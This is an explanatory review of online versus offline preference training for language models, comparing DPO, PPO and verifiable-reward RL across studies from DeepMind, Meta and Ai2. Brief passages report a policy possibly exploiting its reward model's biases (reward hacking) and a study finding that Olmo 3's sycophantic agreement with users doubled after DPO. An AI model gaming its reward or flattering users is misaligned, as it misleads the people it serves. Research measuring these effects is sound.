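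Some reuse of fresh samples did little harm. PPO did about as well with eight updates on each response as with one, probably because it limits the influence of responses that no longer match the policy. Imitating the best of several samples worked better with two updates per sample than with one, but too much reuse kept the policy close to its old behaviour.

### The mode-seeking account

Tajwar and colleagues explain these results by the direction in which training measures the distance to the ideal policy $\pi^*$. The RLHF objective is equal to

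$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \text{constant}.$$

This is the reverse KL divergence, averaged over the policy's own responses. Supervised training on good responses from a fixed dataset instead minimizes the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\,\pi)$, averaged over the target's responses. Forward KL penalizes the policy for giving low probability to any response the target produces, so it is mode-covering. Under reverse KL, which is mode-seeking, the policy can improve quickly by concentrating on some of the good responses.

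If each response has its own adjustable score, one small step changes its log-probability in proportion to

$$\text{forward: } \pi^*-\pi, \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \pi\left[\log\frac{\pi^*}{\pi}+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\right],$$

apart from a constant shared by all responses. Suppose A and B are equally good and C is bad:

| Response | Current policy | Ideal policy | Forward step | Reverse step |
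|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 47.5% | +0.28 | +0.52 |
| B | 5% | 47.5% | +0.43 | +0.20 |
| C | 75% | 5% | −0.70 | −0.72 |

The forward step favours B, which is furthest below its target, while the reverse step favours A, which the policy already generates more often. Both divergences have the same minimum here, so they differ only in the path training takes towards it. That path matters because developers usually stop training long before the minimum.

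Losses that push down the losing response are also mode-seeking on this account, because the probability they free goes disproportionately to responses that are already likely. This explains why DPO often beats plain imitation, but not why online DPO beats offline DPO, since both push down losing responses. Tajwar and colleagues regard new samples and the contrastive loss as complementary. New samples include responses the policy has only just begun to produce, and the loss quickly moves probability between them. In their length tasks, on-policy DPO learned faster than either offline DPO or PPO when the best responses were rare.

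Relying on the policy's own samples also has a limit. The reverse step for a response is multiplied by that response's current probability, so it is almost zero for a response the policy almost never writes, however good the response is.

### When the starting model is weak

That limit may explain why Sun and colleagues found that Zephyr and Phi-2, unlike the stronger Llama-3, at first learned more from dataset responses than from their own samples. This seems to contradict Tajwar's result, because the weaker models presumably produced good responses only rarely, and fresh samples should help most in that case.

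Sampling new responses often lets a policy change gradually. A model that writes long responses will sometimes write a slightly shorter one, and after a few updates still shorter ones become common. Sun and colleagues sampled two responses per prompt at the start of each round, then trained on about 61,000 pairs in batches of 128, which is roughly 480 updates without new samples. If both responses in a pair were poor, the policy learned little from them, and it could not build on a small improvement until the next round. Their results are therefore evidence about iterative DPO, not about training that refreshes the samples after every update.

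They attribute the early value of outside data to its variety, and argue that quality matters more later. To separate these qualities from closeness, they trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3, which were better than the dataset's responses but less varied. The figures are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Source of the pairs | Training from the SFT model | Training after a round on the dataset |
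|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 20.77% | 23.77% |
| Llama-3 | 13.53% | 29.32% |
| Zephyr itself | 13.70% | 33.28% |

When training started from the SFT model, it made almost no difference whether Llama-3 or Zephyr had written the narrower pairs. After a round of training on the dataset, Llama-3's pairs helped much more than further dataset pairs, so some of the benefit attributed to on-policy data can come from another model's good responses. Zephyr's own samples still did four points better than Llama-3's, even though Llama-3 was the stronger model at that point (24.59% against 20.77%). The samples' closeness to the model being trained therefore probably helped in its own right.

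Sun and colleagues also devised a test for choosing the data. The developer samples two responses to each of 2,000 prompts from the model being trained, and a preference model compares them with the two responses in the dataset. If the sampled responses win more than half the comparisons, the model should be trained on its own samples. They estimate that the test takes 3.2% as much computation as one training pass. Llama-3's responses won 62% of these comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%.

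Across five models and two rounds of DPO, the test identified the better source in 14 of 15 cases. The exception was Zephyr after a round on its own samples. Its responses won 58% of the comparisons, but it then gained 8.5 points from the dataset and only 5.5 from more of its own responses. The record is slightly weaker than it sounds because nine of the cases involved Phi-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, whose win rates on the 805-prompt benchmark were all below 10%. At that level, a one-point difference could easily be noise.

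How fresh the samples must be and whether offline data suffices depend on the dataset as much as on the model. If the dataset included better responses from other sources, the same model's samples would look less useful. These answers also depend on the preference model, which had only 0.4 billion parameters in these experiments.

### When the labels may not hold up

New responses are useful only if the labeller can judge them. Guo and colleagues found that online DPO lost its lead on summarization with smaller annotator models. A reward model can also become less reliable as the policy drifts. *CroCo*, the 2026 study of multilingual training, cites this kind of failure to explain a rare case in which online DPO did worse than offline DPO.

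*CroCo* compared offline and online DPO by training EuroLLM-9B and testing it on Danish tasks such as reading comprehension and general knowledge. Offline DPO raised the average score about 0.6 points by step 200 and kept the gain. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model and fluctuated more. The same external reward model, trained on English preferences, scored the responses in both runs. *CroCo* argues that online training let the policy exploit the reward model's biases, whereas offline training used the reward model's scores only once, before the policy had changed.

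This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. A policy that exploits its reward model typically improves at first and then gets worse, but this one hardly changed. Without a record of reward rising while quality fell, it is just as plausible that the policy learned very little.

The two runs also used different pairs. For the offline run, EuroLLM wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and the researchers paired the best with one about two standard deviations below the average, a gap that earlier work had found effective. For the online run, they used only 16 responses per prompt to save computation. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, the best of 64 would be about 2.3 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 16 about 1.8. The online pairs therefore probably had lower-scoring winners and smaller gaps between the two responses. *CroCo* describes the result as suggestive,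 since it covers one language and one online method.

The offline side of this comparison also used the model's own responses. The result is evidence that a large, carefully selected batch from the starting model can be enough for a small gain, but it doesn't show that responses from any source would work. The same study found that another model's responses helped less.

In the Meta experiments, online DPO on chat requests alone, with the reward model as judge, cut Llama's Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both chat and mathematics, with the answer checker judging the mathematics, instead raised accuracy to 57.3% and also improved chat. There was no matching offline run, so frequent sampling may not have caused the drop, but developers who train online evidently need labels that cover the abilities the model should keep.

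### When each sample is expensive

A research agent may have to search the web and read many pages to answer one question, whereas a chat response takes seconds to write. Online training repeats this work thousands of times. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that 50 steps of GRPO with an 8-billion-parameter agent cost about $350 in web searches and took roughly a day, at 20 to 30 minutes per step. Large bursts of searches also risked hitting the search provider's limits.

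They instead trained their agent, OffSeeker, entirely offline. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 successful research sessions from stronger models. The fine-tuned model then attempted each task several times, and a strong language model scored the attempts. They paired the two best attempts with the two worst, kept about 21,000 pairs, and trained the model on them with DPO. The pairs were therefore on-policy when DPO began, like the most successful offline data in other studies.

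DPO improved OffSeeker on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. Its score on BrowseComp-ZH, a set of difficult Chinese web-search questions, rose from 24.2% to 26.6%. WebSailor-32B, a model four times as large that was trained with online reinforcement learning, scored 25.5%. OffSeeker beat WebExplorer-8B, an online-trained agent of its own size, on three benchmarks and trailed it on the other three, including BrowseComp-ZH, where WebExplorer scored 31.8%.

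These comparisons show that offline training can produce a competitive agent, but they don't show that online training would have added little. The agents had different starting models and data, and most of OffSeeker's ability came from imitation. The effect of online training varied widely among the systems for which Zhou and colleagues list scores before and after it. On BrowseComp-ZH, the 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-v2 rose from 28.3% to 44.1%, while DeepDive-9B fell from 15.7% to 15.1%. A matched online run, starting from OffSeeker's SFT model and continuing until it stopped improving, would show how much performance was lost by training offline.

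Offline training also saves less than Zhou and colleagues suggest when they list OffSeeker's search costs as zero, because that figure leaves out the searches needed to create the data. At their price of $1 per 1,000 searches, 33,000 sessions with about 11 tool calls each would cost up to $360, before counting failed attempts and the preference pairs. But a developer pays this only once and others can reuse the sessions, whereas every online run requires paying for new searches.

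Semi-online training could suit such agents better than fully online or fully offline training. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest it for this purpose because the policy can keep training while slow tasks finish. Even one refresh of OffSeeker's data would have required a second set of attempts from the improved agent, using about as many resources as the first. Zephyr gained 12.5 points from one refresh in chat, but nobody has yet reported the same test on a research agent.

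## The industry's move away from static preference datasets

In late 2023, offline DPO on a downloaded dataset was often the last training step for an open model. By 2025, many developers were following it with reinforcement learning on the model's own responses, and some had dropped it. The largest laboratories changed less because they had not relied on one fixed set of comparisons.

### Who relied on fixed pairs

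The OpenAI researchers who fine-tuned language models from human preferences in 2019 found it hard to have people label new samples throughout training, and concluded that collecting labels in batches was a better compromise. Anthropic updated the preference models and policies for the assistant it described in 2022 about once a week, using new human feedback. Meta did much the same for Llama 2 in 2023, having annotators compare responses from recent versions of the model so that the reward model's training data stayed close to the policy's current outputs.

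Most open developers did not have annotators available every week. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes its models' data and code, recounts that later in 2023 the open community improved its models by running DPO on small preference datasets. A well-known example is Zephyr, which Hugging Face released that October after training it on UltraFeedback, a dataset of other models' responses scored by GPT-4. Open developers therefore had the most to change when evidence emerged against using fixed data.

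### New comparisons in every round

Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training. In each round, Meta collected new human comparisons and fine-tuning examples, using its latest models to write the responses, then repeated supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Meta gave annotators harder prompts as the model improved, in areas where it still lagged.

Training within each round was still offline. It was not strictly on-policy even at the first step, because the two responses came from different models, which could differ in their training data and strengths. Llama 3's training fell between fully online and fully offline, with very long intervals between data refreshes.

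Meta trained its reward model on all the preference data collected so far, but used only the latest batches for DPO. This fits the idea that a policy learns best from data close to its current behaviour while a reward model can learn from a wider range, though a design choice is weaker evidence than an experiment. Annotators rated how strongly they preferred the winning response on a four-level scale, and Meta discarded the pairs in the two weakest levels. To stop DPO from making winning responses less likely, Meta added a term that rewards the model for reproducing them.

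Meta had also tried PPO. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, reports that Meta found DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better. So in mid-2024 Meta, one of the largest developers, regularly replaced its preference pairs but decided against online reinforcement learning.

### Adding the model's own responses

Ai2's Tülu 3, released in November 2024, kept a single preference dataset but changed what went into it. As Geng, Ivison and colleagues describe in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), the pipeline started from 271,000 prompts and gathered responses from strong models such as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Ai2 also included responses from Tülu's own SFT model. GPT-4o scored all the responses, and each pair consisted of the highest-scoring response and a lower-scoring one.

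Including on-policy pairs reduces the initial shift between the data and the model, but not the gradual shift during training. Other developers can download the Tülu 3 pairs but benefit less from them, because the on-policy pairs are on-policy only for Tülu's SFT model.

### Online DPO in a public library

Hugging Face's TRL library made fully online preference training available to anyone with a few GPUs. Version 0.10.1, released in 2024, included an online DPO trainer. According to the documentation, the method comes from the OAIF paper by Guo and colleagues.

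The trainer needs only prompts, a model, and either a judge or a reward model. In Hugging Face's example, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters trains on UltraFeedback prompts for about an hour on eight GPUs.

The availability of online DPO in TRL does not show that it is widely used, and Hugging Face has since moved it into the library's experimental package. The "experimental" label may mean little, because the examples in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* from 2026 also import an asynchronous version of GRPO from that package. Hugging Face still offered offline DPO through the library's *DPO Trainer* in August 2026, and one of the examples uses DPO on an existing dataset to reduce hallucinations in a vision-language model.

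### Rewards that a program can check

A larger change came from tasks whose answers a program can check. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Its training reward for mathematics and code came from comparing the final answer with a known one or running tests. Ai2 had used the same idea in Tülu 3 two months earlier and called it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

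For these tasks, RLVR needs no preference data, only problems and a way to check the answers. Online DPO still needs a judge, so developers who adopted RLVR did more than make their preference training more on-policy. DeepSeek still used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, which no program can check.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about how they train their latest models, so most of the evidence for 2025 and 2026 comes from open models. *Large Language Model Post-Training*, an April 2026 survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, describes recent systems as increasingly combining offline supervision, preference optimization, online reinforcement learning and verifier feedback. Google's technical report on Gemma 3 (2025) describes reinforcement learning with rewards from code execution, correct answers to mathematics problems, and reward models trained on human feedback.

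### Why Ai2 went back to fixed pairs

Ai2's next models, described in *Olmo 3* (2025), partly go against the trend. These open models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on fixed pairs, then RLVR. The pairs for the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, contain no responses from Olmo. For each of 200,000 prompts, Qwen3 32B wrote the winning response and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the losing one. The larger model's response was always labeled the winner, without anyone judging the pair.

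Ai2 chose this because further imitation no longer improved the model. Olmo had already trained on more than two million reasoning examples, and fine-tuning a development model further on Qwen3 32B's responses lowered its average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO with the same responses as the preferred ones raised it to 72.9. The Tülu 3 method was also hard to use because it needs responses from a varied pool of models, and few open models at the time published their reasoning.

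The idea comes from Geng and colleagues, who argue that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if both are worse than what it already writes. They showed this in an artificial task where the goal was to write more bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote 5.9 per response. Fine-tuning on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4, but DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1. The model learned to write more headings but went far beyond the examples, making nearly every word a heading, so the experiment also shows over-optimization on fixed data.

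Geng and colleagues repeated Tülu 3's preference training with responses from weaker models. They kept its prompts and 8-billion-parameter starting model, but took the preferred responses from Qwen 2.5 3B and the rejected ones from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The resulting model matched Tülu 3's average over 11 benchmarks. Generating the preferred responses took about 6% of the original computation, and not using GPT-4o for labelling saved about $10,000. Unlike the original dataset, the new one contained none of the model's own responses, so on-policy data was not essential to the average score on these benchmarks. The study did not include an online training run for comparison.

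### Contrast and its limits

This seems to contradict Tang and colleagues, who found that a large contrast between two responses did not help on its own. Ai2's results partly agree with theirs, though. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the non-reasoning version, Ai2 updated its older pipeline with better models to write the responses and a better GPT judge, but the average over nine benchmarks did not improve (55.4, against 55.5 with the old data). Ai2 attributes this to the responses having become so uniformly good that the winner and loser hardly differed, much like the pairs from DeepMind's final online policy. The average rose to 57.4 when Ai2 made sure that weak models contributed responses and always chose the worst response as the loser.

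However, DeepMind's pairs from steps 800 and 4,000 also had a large contrast, and they worked poorly. The two groups measured performance differently, with DeepMind counting wins according to a golden preference model and Ai2 averaging scores on benchmarks such as mathematics and coding. They also trained for different lengths of time. Ai2 made one pass over its data and tuned the amount of data, because scores on some tasks fell after 75,000 to 100,000 pairs. DeepMind's longest offline runs processed 640,000 pairs. No experiment has established whether either difference explains the conflicting results.

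For Olmo 3 Instruct, combining both kinds of pairs gave the best average, 60.4, compared with 57.6 for the Qwen pairs alone. About two-thirds of that gain came from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, so the benefit of combining them may be less general than it appears from the averages.

Later work has found problems with pairs that all come from the same two models. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tried other pairings on a 1-billion-parameter model and found consistently low performance, so a difference in size or ability is not always enough. A student model may also pick up unwanted behaviors. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 7B sycophantically agreed with users. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on the GPT-judged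 pairs alone produced less sycophancy than training on the Qwen pairs alone.

### Fixed pairs before reinforcement learning

Ai2 also tested whether DPO was worth keeping before reinforcement learning. It trained the 7-billion-parameter Think model for 1,000 steps of RLVR, with and without DPO first. The average covers ten benchmarks, and the table shows three of them: AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), LiveCodeBench (programming) and IFEval (following precise instructions).

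| Training | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT, RLVR | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, RLVR | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

The full sequence had the best average, though these are single runs, so a difference of a point or two on one benchmark means little. The skill IFEval tests most clearly needed reinforcement learning, and DPO made no real difference to the final score there. On tasks that RLVR did not improve, the DPO model tended to keep its lead. It also solved more AIME problems than the SFT model when given several attempts, which gives reinforcement learning more correct answers to reward. The comparison did not include online DPO as a replacement for the fixed pairs, so Ai2 showed that the DPO stage was useful, but not that fixed data were the best choice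 for it.

Smaller developers use the same order. The technical report *Limite 1B* (November 2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter model trained first on a teacher model's token probabilities, then with one pass of offline DPO, and then with reinforcement learning.

### What fresh samples cost

Reasoning models make new responses expensive. Olmo 3 Think's averaged more than 10,000 tokens during reinforcement learning, and the model has to write them one token at a time. For the 32-billion-parameter model, Ai2 used 20 machines to generate responses and 8 to train, and the training machines still spent 75% of their time waiting. By its estimate, generation took about 5 times as much computation as training for the 32-billion-parameter model and 14 times as much for the 7-billion one. (The second figure matches the machine counts and idle time. The same calculation for the larger model gives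 about 10.)

Better engineering has made online training faster. In a benchmark on two machines, Ai2 increased its software's speed from 881 to 2,949 tokens per second. Most of the improvement came from replacing the generating model's weights without waiting for it to finish its current responses. One response can therefore come from several versions of the policy, some of them out of date. Controlled experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that training on responses from a slightly outdated policy does little harm.

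Online training also depends on its labeller at every step. Olmo 3's reward for open-ended chat is a score from Qwen3 32B, and its reward for code requires running tests on a cloud service. Even accurate rewards can improve one skill while weakening another. When Ai2 trained only on instructions that a program could check, scores rose on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but chat quality on AlpacaEval fell. Mixing in other tasks prevented the drop. Extending the 32-billion-parameter model's reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps raised its score on IFBench, another test of following instructions, by 20 points but lowered its AlpacaEval score by 5.

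The responses from an online run are also less useful to others than a preference dataset. DeepMind's shuffling test showed that the same pairs can lose much of their value when a policy trains on them at the wrong time. Developers can still share the prompts and the means of checking answers, and Ai2 published about 105,000 such prompts for Olmo 3 Think. But the usefulness of a prompt also depends somewhat on the model being trained. Ai2 ran the 7-billion-parameter model on each problem eight times and removed the problems it solved more than 62.5% of the time, because a model learns nothing from a problem it always gets right. To save computation, Ai2 then started from the same filtered list for the 32-billion-parameter model, although the larger model would solve more of the problems easily.

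### How much the DeepMind studies changed

Guo and colleagues influenced TRL, and Hugging Face credits them by name. Their link to Olmo 3 is looser. Michael Noukhovitch, who helped write TRL's online DPO trainer, also led the study of asynchronous RLHF that Ai2 cites for its training system. But Ai2 also compares that system to ones built for game-playing agents in 2017 and 2018, so the system's design does not depend on the DeepMind work.

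The performance-gap study by Tang and colleagues clearly influenced research, since several later theories and experiments set out to explain its result. Its effect on developers' training recipes is much harder to establish. Meta credits Llama 2 for Llama 3's repeated rounds, and Llama 2 came out in July 2023, before either DeepMind study. Meta also released the first Llama 3 models in April 2024, a month before the performance-gap study appeared. The fact that Meta's practice agrees with the study's findings is therefore not evidence that the study influenced Meta.

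Reasoning models are the better-supported cause of the later move to reinforcement learning. Lanchantin and colleagues attribute DPO's earlier popularity to the simplicity of offline training, and the spread of GRPO to its success in training reasoning models. Checkable rewards made this success possible because they score mathematics and code without a labeller, and these are the areas where a learned reward model is easiest to exploit. Ai2 also traces its algorithm to GRPO and later refinements of it.

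Faster generation reduced the time needed to run every online method, so it helps explain when the change happened but not why developers chose RLVR over online DPO. Cheaper AI labelling made OAIF possible, but it also made large fixed datasets cheap. GPT-4o's labels for Tülu 3 cost less than four cents per prompt.

The DeepMind studies were probably not the main cause of the move away from static preference datasets. If they had been, developers would most likely have kept preference training and moved it online. Some did, but Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and *Limite 1B* all kept DPO offline and added reinforcement learning after it.
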